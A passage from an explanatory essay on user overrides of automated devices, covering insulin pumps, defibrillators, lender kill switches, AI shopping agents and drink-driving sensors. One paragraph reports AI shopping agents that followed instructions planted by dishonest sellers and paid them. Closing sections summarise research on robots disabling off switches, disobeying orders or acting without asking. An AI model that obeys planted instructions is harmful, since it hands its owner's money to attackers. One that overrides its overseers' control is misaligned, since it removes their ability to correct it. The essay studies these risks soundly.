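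Injecting with a pen while the automation is running is dangerous, since the controller does not know about the extra insulin. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110 and the current reading is 250. The correct dose is

(250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units

An hour later the reading is still 220, and the patient considers a second dose. The same calculation gives 2.2 units. But the first dose has lowered glucose by only 30 mg/dL so far, which accounts for 0.6 units, so 2.2 units have yet to act. A calculator that subtracts those units recommends no second dose. If the patient injects another 2.2 units, 4.4 units are still to act, enough in theory to lower the reading from 220 to zero. The patient could lose consciousness long before glucose fell that far.

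Pausing the pump is safer, but it works slowly. Insulin already under the skin can keep working for several hours, so someone whose glucose is falling fast also needs sugar. A long pause risks dangerously high glucose, because pumps use only fast-acting insulin and the patient has no slower-acting insulin in their body.

### Harm from the device and from the patient

Automation has generally made patients safer. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* randomly assigned 252 people, aged 2 to 80, to an automated system or to injections. Among those whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled, automation cut the time spent with low glucose by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day. The automated group had 1.82 cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years, or about one case in a six-month trial of this size.

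Some of the worst events in trials of automated insulin delivery happened when the automation was off or a simpler part broke. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a Cambridge study of 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, in which the one episode of severe hypoglycaemia in the automated period came while the algorithm was not operating. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, one of the 46 people using automation developed ketoacidosis because the tubing set that carries insulin into the body had failed. Nobody in that trial had severe hypoglycaemia, but the automated group contributed only about eleven and a half patient-years, so the true rate could still be as high as 26 per 100 patient-years. Small trials therefore cannot rule out rare harm from the algorithm.

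Patients also have to manage when the automation stops working. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a trial with 36 adults, the automated system was operational 90.2 percent of the time, which left patients without it for more than two hours a day. Patients therefore need manual dosing regularly, and a system that made it hard to reach would be unsafe even if its algorithm never made a mistake.

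Recalls reveal rarer faults than trials do, because far more people use the products. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash repeatedly and drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA listed 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors read too low for long periods, and linked the fault to 736 reports of serious injury and seven deaths worldwide. A false low reading can make a controller withhold insulin, and can lead a patient who takes over to make the same mistake. Patients need accurate information to override the controller safely, so people who use these systems should keep a separate finger-prick meter.

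### Patients who built their own systems

From about 2014, some patients and parents wrote their own controllers for insulin pumps instead of waiting for manufacturers, and shared them online. Many of these controllers relied on a security weakness in older commercial pumps, and Medtronic recalled pumps with such a weakness in 2019. Patients could use the weakness to seek better treatment, but regulators had to consider that a stranger might use it too.

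*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using one of these systems, called Loop. Over six months, their time in the recommended glucose range rose from 67 to 73 percent. The study had no control group, and its participants already managed their diabetes unusually well, so it does not show what would happen if every patient tried Loop.

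Better evidence came from the CREATE trial in New Zealand. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the trial's design, which compared an automated system using a patient-developed algorithm with a pump and sensor that patients managed themselves. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues reported in 2022 that, after 24 weeks, the 97 participants' time with glucose in the target range was 14 percentage points higher in the automated group than in the other. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The researchers supplied the equipment and supported the participants, whereas a parent assembling a system at home would have neither form of help.

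The FDA warned patients in 2019 against unauthorized systems, after someone using one received an overdose and needed medical treatment. In January 2023 the agency cleared a version of Loop developed by the non-profit Tidepool. This was a good response because the agency did not have to approve every home-built system, and the patients' work became something a company could test, supply and recall.

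An adult who builds a pump controller for themselves mostly risks their own life, which is a strong reason to let them. Parents who build one for a diabetic child are putting the child at risk, and the youngest person in Lum's study was one year old. These parents already make dosing decisions that could kill the child several times a day, so a ban would not spare the child from amateur dosing. But regulators have a better case for requiring medical supervision when the user is a child than when the user is an adult.

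### Switching off a defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Patients often compare the shock to a kick in the chest. The device can save someone with years to live, but in someone dying of cancer or heart failure, it may deliver painful shocks in the last hours and add very little time.

Patients cannot switch off an implanted defibrillator themselves. A clinician, or a manufacturer's technician acting on a clinician's order, does it with a special programmer. Clinicians can also suspend the shocks on most models by holding a magnet over the device. The shocks stay suspended while the magnet is in place, so a hospice nurse can help before anyone arrives with a programmer. Many defibrillators are also pacemakers, and the pacing can continue after the shocks are turned off.

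The authority to switch off a defibrillator comes from the patient. In Britain and the United States, an adult able to make the decision may refuse medical treatment, including treatment that has already begun, even if death will follow. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), the English High Court held that doctors had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman on a ventilator against her wishes. If the patient can no longer decide, doctors may turn to an earlier written refusal or to someone with legal power to decide for the patient, under rules that vary between countries. The Heart Rhythm Society, the American professional body for heart rhythm specialists, concluded in 2010 that switching off a defibrillator at a patient's request is neither euthanasia nor assisted suicide. A doctor who objects on grounds of conscience may decline, but should find a colleague who will do it.

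This is a right over the patient's body, so it does not depend on who owns the device. It would be the same if a hospital had only lent the patient the defibrillator.

Some ethicists have suggested that a device inside the body, unlike a ventilator, may have become part of the patient, as a transplanted kidney does. Disabling it would then look more like injuring someone than ending a treatment. This argument is weak for a defibrillator, because switching off the shocks requires no surgery and changes nothing unless a dangerous rhythm occurs, in which case the patient dies of the heart's own failure. Doctors find it harder to turn off a pacemaker in someone whose heart barely beats without it, because death can follow within minutes. The patient has the same right to refuse, but the speed gives doctors a reason to check more carefully that the patient understands.

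The usual failure is that nobody discusses switching the defibrillator off. Nathan Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 people who had died with one implanted. Clinicians had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases, and eight of the patients had received a shock in their last minutes. Relatives can misremember, but the devices record the shocks they give. Annika Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) examined 125 defibrillators removed after death and found that 31 percent had given a shock in the last 24 hours of life. About half of the patients had an order not to resuscitate them, and most of those patients' defibrillators were still set to give shocks a day before death.

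Requiring a clinician therefore has a drawback, but giving patients their own switch would be risky. Someone who has just had several shocks in a row may be in pain and terrified, and may want something different the next morning. A short conversation with a clinician protects that person, but only if the clinician can come quickly, including to a patient's home at night. Before they implant the device, doctors should discuss switching it off with patients.

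Better programming has done more to prevent mistaken shocks from implanted defibrillators than any override could, because a shock arrives within seconds, often too fast for anyone to intervene. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to conventional settings or to settings that made the device wait longer or react only to faster rhythms. About 5 percent of patients with the changed settings received inappropriate treatment, compared with 20 percent of those with conventional settings, and fewer of them died.

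### Tesla and Hurricane Irma

In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, a Tesla owner who was trying to leave asked the company for more range. Tesla had sold cheaper versions of the Model S and Model X with a 75 kilowatt-hour battery that software limited to about 60, and owners could normally pay thousands of dollars to remove the limit. The company unlocked the full battery in that owner's car and in others in the area until 16 September, which gave them roughly 30 to 40 extra miles.

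Tesla was right to unlock the extra battery capacity, but the owners were not entitled to expect it. They had paid less for a car with a shorter range, much as another buyer might choose a smaller fuel tank. Without the software limit, Tesla might have fitted a smaller battery, with no extra capacity to unlock.

But the limit protected only Tesla's revenue, which is a poor reason to leave someone unable to reach a charger in a hurricane. Owners were lucky that one of them asked, that the company agreed and that the cars could still receive the command. A storm can knock out the mobile network, and a bankrupt manufacturer cannot answer a request. The next emergency may also affect twelve people on one road rather than a whole state, and get no publicity.

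A metered override in the car would not depend on any of this. The owner could unlock the whole battery for, say, three days a year without contacting anyone, and the manufacturer could charge a modest fee afterwards for use outside a declared emergency. Some owners would use the days for a holiday and the manufacturer would lose a little money, but that loss is worth accepting for a feature that might get a family out of a flood zone.

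### What separates a life-saving override from a dangerous one

How much freedom an override should give depends above all on who gets hurt if its user is wrong.

| Override | Who bears the risk | How fast it acts | Does it work without outside power or a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical door release | Mostly the people in the car, if it is moving | At once | Yes |
| Pausing insulin | The patient | Slowly, as earlier doses wear off | Yes, while the pump's battery lasts, and the patient can also disconnect it |
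| Extra insulin | The patient | Over several hours, and nobody can take it back | Yes, with a pen or syringe |
| Switching off a defibrillator's shocks | The patient | At once, and a clinician can reverse it | It needs no network, but it does need a clinician's equipment |
| Unlocking spare battery capacity | The manufacturer, which may lose a sale | At once, if the command arrives | Not in 2017 |

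When the risk falls on the user, the legal right to override should depend mostly on whether that person understands the choice. A driver who speeds to hospital also endangers strangers, which justifies limiting how far that override can go. When only a company's income is at risk, an emergency override should be easy to get.

People in a burning car may have only a minute or two, so any permission they need must already be built into the car. A telephone line is too slow for that, and it was too slow even for a robotaxi passenger whose car was circling a car park and not on fire. How quickly someone can correct a mistake also matters. Someone can reopen a closed door or switch a defibrillator back on, but a patient who has injected too much insulin can only treat the effects. Checks beforehand matter more when nobody can undo the action, so an insulin pump should warn the patient about insulin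 that has yet to act, even if it then lets the patient decide.

Emergencies often cut the power or the network that an override relies on. A car that wrongly refuses to start near a wildfire needs an override stored in the car, because the fire may already have burned the phone mast. But losing the connection should not switch every device off. A door without power should open by hand, while an insulin pump that loses its network has to keep delivering insulin, or the patient could be in hospital by the next day.

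## Which financial decisions should need a person's consent?

People can often undo a machine's mistaken purchase by returning the item, which isn't possible with an injected dose of insulin. The difficulty with money is that a household may make dozens of payments a month, and people who have to approve every one soon stop reading what they approve.

Lenders can also use a device against its owner, for example by disabling a car after a missed payment. Unlike a shopping agent, which needs its owner's permission to spend, a lender doesn't need the borrower's permission to collect a genuine debt. The borrower therefore needs other protection, chiefly a warning and a way to use the car in an emergency.

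### From reordering detergent to choosing it

In 2015 Amazon introduced the Dash Button, a wireless button that ordered more of one household product when someone pressed it. By default it ignored further presses until the first order had arrived, which prevented accidental repeat orders. But buyers could not see the current price before they pressed. In January 2019 a Munich appeal court held that this broke German consumer law, and Amazon stopped selling the buttons soon afterwards. Printers that order their own ink involve the owner even less, because the owner agrees once and does not have to press a button for each order.

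One approval can cover far more than the person giving it realizes. Apple's app store used to accept further purchases for 15 minutes after a parent typed a password to allow one in a child's game, without requiring the password again. According to the FTC, one woman's daughter spent $2,600 in a single game. Apple agreed in 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million.

Automatic reordering buys a product the owner has already chosen, but an AI shopping agent chooses both the product and the seller, and irrelevant details can influence its choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports randomized trials in a mock online shop, where researchers shuffled the products, added labels such as "sponsored", and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Moving a product to a different position greatly changed how often agents picked it, and different models favoured different positions. Agents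 made fewer mistakes when the gap in price or rating was larger, which suggests that most of their mistakes do the buyer little harm.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a simulation in which position matters much more than merit. The simulated agent gives each product a score

U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B

where q is quality, p is price and B adds up the agent's biases. Differences in quality and price change the score by about 0.15, while a good position can add 1.30. In the usual version of this kind of model, an agent comparing two products picks the better one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is its lead in score. If both products have equally good positions, d is 0.15 and the better one wins 54 percent of the time. If the worse product has the best position, d is −1.15 and the better one wins only 24 percent of the time. The simulation took the size of the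 position effect from earlier research, so it isn't independent evidence that real agents shop this badly.

Manipulation can cost the owner much more. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI agents buying from other AI agents in a simulated market. Businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying first as from offering better quality. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to dishonest sellers who had planted instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Models have improved a lot since then, so these failure rates are probably out of date, but sellers still have an incentive to look for tricks that work on newer models.

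### How payment systems record permission

The simplest control is a spending cap, such as a card that the bank limits to $50 a week. A cap limits the loss but doesn't help the agent buy the right thing. Some systems require the buyer to confirm each purchase, as OpenAI's Instant Checkout did when it launched in ChatGPT in September 2025. For those purchases, the payment company Stripe issued a token that worked only for one merchant and up to a set amount.

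Signed mandates let an agent buy something while its owner is asleep. Google announced a standard for them, AP2, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organizations. Suppose an owner wants running shoes for under $120. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts these limits and the owner signs them digitally, creating an "open" mandate. When the agent finds a pair, the shop signs a record of the items and the price. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate containing a code calculated from that record. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the code will no longer match. Before any money moves, the shop and the payment provider each check that the purchase fits the owner's limits. An owner who is present can sign the final purchase directly.

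The most important safeguard is the screen where the owner gives consent. AP2 requires ordinary software, not a language model, to run this screen, because the shopping agent might be the attacker. An agent that controlled the screen could describe a $900 purchase as a $90 one.

A mandate proves that a purchase stayed within the owner's limits, but not that it was a good one. Shoes at $119 pass every check even if another shop sells them for $70. Asking the owner to confirm would not help much unless the screen also showed the cheaper pair. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but a careful payment provider would track attempts itself rather than rely on the agent to obey.

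PayPal cited unclear accountability as one reason to adopt a common standard. The signed records help by showing what the owner allowed, but AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others. That gap will matter more if agents start using instant bank transfers, which are planned for AP2 and are usually harder to reverse than card payments.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It allows software to make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. It also lets people cancel an order they placed by mistake through someone else's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

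That protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no review page. It applies poorly when the customer's own agent orders 100, since the customer made no error and the agent was not the shop's. The customer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or the shop's returns policy. A review page would not help much, because an AI agent can click through it in a fraction of a second.

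Federal law also limits what consumers lose to unauthorized payments, generally to $50 on a credit card, or on a debit card if they report its loss within two business days. But if the owner gave the agent the card, a bank can argue that the payment was authorized, even if the purchase was a bad one. The owner's case is stronger if a seller planted instructions that took over the agent, though it is unclear how the rules apply then.

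European law protects consumers better when an agent makes a mistake. People who buy online generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, whether the mistake was theirs or the software's. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. The right does not cover food that spoils, made-to-order goods, or hotel rooms and concert tickets for a fixed date. Under EU law, consumers are also not bound by an order unless the order button makes clear that pressing it creates a duty to pay, but this does little for owners who never see the button because their software places the order.

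### Asking less often

Constant requests for consent teach people to click "yes". Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell (2010) varied the consent dialogue shown to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. More than half took less than eight seconds to respond, and users were more likely to accept when the dialogue looked like a software licence, which most people have accepted many times without reading. Brain scans by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed a large drop in visual processing the second time people saw the same security warning.

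People do not ignore every warning, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of security certificate warnings, which were often false alarms, but less than a quarter of malware warnings. An agent that asks only about serious matters therefore has a reasonable chance of getting a considered answer.

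Suppose an agent makes 60 purchases a month, including one mistake that costs $500 and two that cost $20 each. If it asks about all 60 and its owner reads one request in twenty, the requests save an average of 0.05 × $540 = $27. If it asks about only three purchases, including the $500 mistake, and its owner reads four requests in five, they save an average of 0.8 × $500 = $400. The reading rates are assumptions, but asking about everything would still save less unless the owner read nearly three-quarters of the 60 requests.

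### When is a decision major?

A rule that requires confirmation for major decisions has to define "major". The table compares three definitions for two households, one with $2,000 a month after tax and one with $12,000. Five percent of monthly income is $100 for the first household and $600 for the second.

| Decision | Ask above $200 | Ask above 5% of monthly income | Ask if nobody can undo it |
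|---|---|---|---|
| $60 of fresh food | Neither household | Neither | Both |
| $150 non-refundable train ticket | Neither | The poorer household | Both |
| $400 washing machine with free returns | Both | The poorer household | Neither |
| Cancelling home insurance to save $90 a month | Neither | Neither | Both, since a fire may come before a new policy |

A fixed sum is the easiest test for a bank to apply. EU payment rules already let banks skip the stronger identity check for online payments of up to €30. To stop someone from splitting a large payment into small ones, the bank must check again once the unchecked payments exceed €100 in total or five in number. But under a fixed sum, $150 counts as equally minor for both households, although it is more than two days' income for the poorer one.

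A consent limit set as a share of the owner's income reflects the potential harm better than a fixed dollar limit, but somebody has to know the income. The owner's device could calculate the limit in dollars and send the payment provider only that figure. Requiring consent for irreversible decisions would cover those that people most need to get right the first time, but if this were the only rule, the agent would have to ask every week before buying perishable groceries such as lettuce.

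A better test combines income and irreversibility by looking at how much money the owner could not get back:

unrecoverable loss = price − likely refund + cost of returning it

If the agent asks only when the money that can't be recovered from a purchase exceeds 5 percent of monthly income, it asks the poorer household about the train ticket and neither household about the food. It doesn't ask either household about the washing machine, which costs $30 to send back. But the poorer household might miss its rent while it waits for the $400 refund, so the agent should also ask before any purchase that would leave too little in the account for upcoming bills. It should also add up small losses over the month.

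The 5 percent limit is a judgement, and owners should be able to change it. Some decisions should always need a person's consent, including borrowing money, pledging a home as security and cancelling insurance, because the sum that changes hands that day is a poor guide to what they could eventually cost. There is a good case for a law requiring confirmation of these decisions, but a weaker one for a law setting the limit on ordinary purchases such as shoes.

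### When a lender disables the car

A starter-interrupt device connects to a car's ignition and lets a lender prevent the car from starting by sending a command over a mobile network. Lenders use the devices mostly with subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records. *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era* (Elvy, 2024) quotes a supplier's estimate that up to 70 percent of subprime borrowers' cars have this kind of technology. Suppliers have an interest in making their product seem normal, so the true share may be lower.

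In 2014 the New York Times reported that Mary Bolender of Las Vegas could not start her van to take her daughter, who had asthma and a high fever, to the emergency room. She was three days behind on a payment. Another borrower alleged that a lender had disabled her car while she was driving on a highway. Elvy describes a man in Georgia whose car left him stranded at night in 2022, two years after he said he had paid off the loan.

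These are individual accounts, but a federal case shows that mistakes can happen on a large scale. USASF, a company that collected car-loan payments for a chain of used-car dealers, sounded warning beeps for four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024), USASF admitted to regulators that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. In at least 5,200 of these cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay, and in at least another 1,500, the company had promised not to disable the car. It also sounded more than 71,000 mistaken warnings. Nobody has published the total number of disablements, so the error rate is unknown.

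The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued over this and other practices. USASF was bankrupt by November 2024, when the court awarded a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million for consumers, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing LLC*.

### The lenders' case

Lenders argue that the devices help people they would otherwise turn away. Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine, points out that having a car can determine whether someone has a job. Another article in the magazine asks what a mother with a sick child would do in an emergency if the lender had towed her car. With a starter-interrupt device, she would only have to make a phone call.

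The comparison is fair only if the lender would already have towed the car. USASF generally disabled cars when borrowers were five days late but did not repossess them until borrowers were 60 days late. During the 55 days in between, the borrower would otherwise have had a working car. The phone call also works only if someone answers at two in the morning.

A stronger argument for remote locks is that they help people get credit. In a randomized experiment in Uganda, Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram studied loans for school fees secured on home solar systems that the lender could lock remotely. The locks reduced defaults by 19 percentage points, and access to the loans increased school enrolment. The experiment makes it plausible that a ban on remote locks would leave some people without a loan, although locks may affect American car loans differently, and a family stranded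 on a road at night is in more danger than one without solar power for an evening. Requiring a delay before the lock takes effect and a way to start the car in an emergency would probably preserve much of the benefit, because borrowers who didn't pay would still expect to lose the car eventually.

Only half a dozen states had rules in 2018 on devices that let lenders disable a borrower's car, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late payment a kill switch can strand you and your car* (2018). New York's rule, passed that year, requires only a notice that the creditor may disable the car, according to Quinn and Munro's *Implications of New York Starter Interrupt Device Law Remain Unclear* (2018). California used to require a warning at least 48 hours before the car was disabled, according to the California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015). It now also requires an earlier warning, five days ahead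 for borrowers who pay weekly and ten days ahead for others, according to the text on FindLaw. In an emergency, the borrower must be able to start the car for at least 24 hours after the dealer first disables it. California's rule covers only dealers who lend to their own customers.

Nevada's law, also on FindLaw, is the best model. A lender must wait at least 30 days after a missed payment and give 48 hours' notice before disabling a car. The 30-day wait would have spared Bolender. The lender may never stop a running engine. It must also let borrowers override the shutoff in an emergency at least twice per payment period, for at least 24 hours each time, and borrowers cannot waive this right.

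Nevada's law exempts car manufacturers and their finance companies, which leaves a large gap. A manufacturer may not need a separate device, since many new cars already have a mobile connection. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, has warned that software built into new cars could do the same job.

### Crootof's argument for liability

Repossession used to be slow and expensive, so lenders often negotiated first. Their agents also had to avoid a "breach of the peace", and in some states they had to leave if the owner simply objected aloud. In *The Internet of Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) argues that remote disablement removes these restraints while contracts protect the company from being sued. The small print disclaims liability and tells customers that the company may disable the product, so they can hardly claim that the company interfered without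 permission. If a company disables a car and a stranger attacks the stranded driver, a court may blame only the stranger.

Crootof proposes that companies have a duty to alter or disable a device remotely only when this is reasonably safe. Courts could refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for physical injury. They could also let people sue over an "interference defect", as they already can over dangerous faults in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. The standard would be stricter when a company acts for its own profit than when it is trying to protect users. For devices on which a life depends, such as an implant, the company might owe the user loyalty, somewhat as a doctor does. Crootof thinks even the weakest such duty would have covered the seller of an internet-connected garage-door opener who cut off a customer in 2017 over a bad review.

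Crootof accepts that remote disablement can widen credit and prevent confrontations with repossession agents. Her proposal would make companies pay for some of the harm that currently falls on borrowers, which is fair, since only the company decides when to send the command. But it's hard to say in advance which disablements are reasonable, because somebody could urgently need almost any disabled car that night, and a jury would learn this only afterwards. Under fixed rules like Nevada's, lenders and borrowers know in advance what is allowed. Such rules also help before anyone gets hurt, whereas a right to sue a bankrupt lender may be worth nothing. Liability works better as a backstop for cases that lawmakers did not foresee.

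Advance notice, one of Crootof's smaller suggestions, would have prevented many of USASF's errors. Connecticut requires 15 days' notice that states the alleged breach and gives someone to contact, so a borrower who has already paid can prove it. EU data-protection law offers a similar protection by restricting fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can usually demand that a human review it. This rule would probably apply when a lender's computer disables a car without human involvement.

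Snopes confirmed that in February 2023 the US patent office published a Ford application for a car that could repossess itself. *Ford patents self-driving car that will take itself back to showroom* reports that the car would first show messages about the missed payments and would drive itself away only as a last resort. Ford said it had no plans to use the idea, and The Drive's *Ford abandons self repossessing car tech at least for now* later found the application listed as abandoned. Companies apply for many patents they never use, so the application is weak evidence of what Ford intended. If a manufacturer builds such a car, the law should require a person to check it before it leaves, because a repossession agent can hear the owner object and can see a child asleep on the back seat.

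## Should the owner's decision prevail over the device's?

Nevada's emergency start lets a borrower override a lender's computer without having to persuade anyone. Some borrowers will use it to save a life, but others will use it for ordinary trips such as shopping. Whether an override like this does more good than harm depends on how often the device is wrong and whether people use the override mainly in those cases.

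A simple rule combines the two. Let p be the share of refusals that are false, q the chance that the user overrides a false refusal, and r the chance that the user overrides a correct one. A false refusal costs the user W on average, and overriding a correct refusal causes harm of H on average. An override helps when

p × q × W > (1 − p) × r × H

The left side is the loss that the override prevents, averaged over all refusals, and the right side is the harm it lets through.

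### An override for a drink-driving sensor

For a car that tests every driver for alcohol with 99.9 percent accuracy, the earlier estimate of false refusals gives p = 0.64. The figures in NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress also give a rough value for H. Multiplying its count of deaths by its value of about $14.1 million each, and dividing by the number of impaired trips, gives an average harm per impaired trip of

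12,429 × $14.1 million ÷ 127 million ≈ $1,380

Nobody has measured q or r, because no such car is on sale. Suppose that sober drivers override 90 percent of false refusals and impaired drivers override 70 percent of correct ones. The override then breaks even when a false refusal costs

W = (0.36 × 0.7 × $1,380) ÷ (0.64 × 0.9) ≈ $600

Most false refusals would cost much less than $600. The driver takes a taxi, finds someone else to drive or arrives late, at a cost of perhaps $50. Emergencies raise the average because each death is valued at $14.1 million. But to raise it from $50 to $600, about one false refusal in 26,000 would have to cause a death. With 227 million false refusals a year, that would be almost 9,000 deaths, which is hard to believe. On these numbers, an unrestricted override probably does more harm than good.

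The inputs are rough. The deaths are from 2023, the total number of trips from 2022, the impaired trips from 2020, and the value of a life is in 2024 dollars. The number of impaired trips looks like the weakest figure. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates it by asking people how often in the past 30 days they drove after "perhaps too much to drink" and multiplying by twelve. Its current estimate is 125 million. This number hardly affects the result, though. If people made twice as many impaired trips, the sensor would make twice as many correct refusals, but each trip would be half as dangerous, so the two changes would cancel out.

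The sensor's accuracy and the range of harm included matter far more. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) estimates that crashes involving someone over the limit did $296 billion of harm in 2019, including injuries and lost quality of life as well as deaths. The estimate covers all such crashes, whether or not alcohol caused them.

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of a false refusal |
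|---|---|
| None | $600 |
| The sensor is 98% accurate | $30 |
| The sensor is 99% accurate | $60 |
| The sensor is 99.99% accurate | $6,000 |
| Impaired drivers override 90% of refusals, as sober drivers do | $770 |
| Impaired drivers override only 10% | $90 |
| H includes injuries | $1,000 |

At 98 percent accuracy, the price of a taxi is enough to justify an override. NHTSA knows of no sensor close to 99.9 percent accuracy, so if regulators required one of today's sensors, they should also require an override. The case for an override would weaken as sensors improved.

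Regulators could also require a limited override, such as one that allows a single recorded start at low speed. If these limits cut r to 0.2 and H to a quarter of its value, the break-even cost would fall from $600 to about $43, although a slow trip would save the driver less of what they stood to lose.

Another possibility is to offer the override only when the reading is near the limit, where sensors make most of their mistakes and drivers are less dangerous. Of the 11,904 people who died in 2024 in crashes with a driver over the limit, 68 percent died in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.15, almost twice the limit. An override that stopped working at 0.12, for example, would help many sober or nearly sober drivers and still stop the most dangerous drivers. It would not help a sober driver whose car picked up a drunk passenger's breath and read 0.2.

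H is an average, and it should account for cases where overriding a correct refusal does some good, such as when a driver who has been drinking gets a dying person to hospital.

Adding everything up in dollars also raises an ethical objection, because enough missed errands can then outweigh a death. Someone who rejects that would compare only the deaths on each side, which makes the override harder to justify at any level of accuracy.

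### A machine that is unsure what its owner wants

A drink-driving sensor measures one thing, but a household robot or a shopping agent has the vaguer task of working out what its owner wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to stop it. The person knows the action's value but cannot write down all her preferences for the robot in advance.

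Suppose a cleaning robot wants to throw out a box of old papers. There is an 80 percent chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case the owner gains 10, and a 20 percent chance that they include something precious, in which case she loses 20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the robot waits and the owner always decides correctly, she lets it throw out rubbish and stops it otherwise, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot built to benefit her therefore does better by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is better whenever the action might turn out either well or badly.

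But the owner can make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. The robot does better to act without her once she is wrong more than a third of the time. If the robot is certain the papers are rubbish, it gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever she makes a mistake. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

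For a robot whose beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from waiting as

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how closely the person's choice follows the true value, and c is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person reversed its best guess at random.

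Making a robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner values would make it always wait, but would also leave it unable to identify which plans are worth proposing. The resulting loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

The game assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit the person with the switch. This assumption fits the cleaning robot and a warning that protects only the user. But a lender's starter-interrupt device serves the lender, and Volvo's speed cap also protects people outside the car, so the game does not support an owner's override of either.

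### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what the person wants before deciding whether to obey. The ideal robot always obeys a person who always orders the best action, but if the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying. The worse the person's decisions, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because bad orders are poor evidence of it.

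Blind obedience therefore leaves most owners worse off, but disobedience helps only if the robot's model includes the things the owner cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model left some out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always followed orders.

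A thermostat might have a model of its owner's comfort and electricity bill but no way to represent a newborn baby. If the owner turned the heating up for the baby at three in the morning, the order would look like a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and check how often its model would have chosen the same action. If the model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until models improve.

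The simulations modeled people as formulas that made mistakes in a regular pattern, so the results cannot show how often a real thermostat should obey its owner. The warning about missing features is more widely useful. No manufacturer can list everything that might matter in a stranger's house, and the owner usually knows what is missing. That is a good reason to give the owner the final decision when only the owner stands to lose.

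### When the device knows more

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot should sometimes act without asking the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

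| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | Gain of 3 | Loss of 5, because the computer crashes |
| New system | Loss of 1 | Gain of 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say yes only on the new system, and the average gain is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The person gives the same answers under both policies, so the whole improvement comes from running old code on the old system, where the person would have turned it down.

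The assistant could more simply tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial measures are less reliable, because giving the person more information, or allowing only a few words of communication, can make it best for the machine to defer less often.

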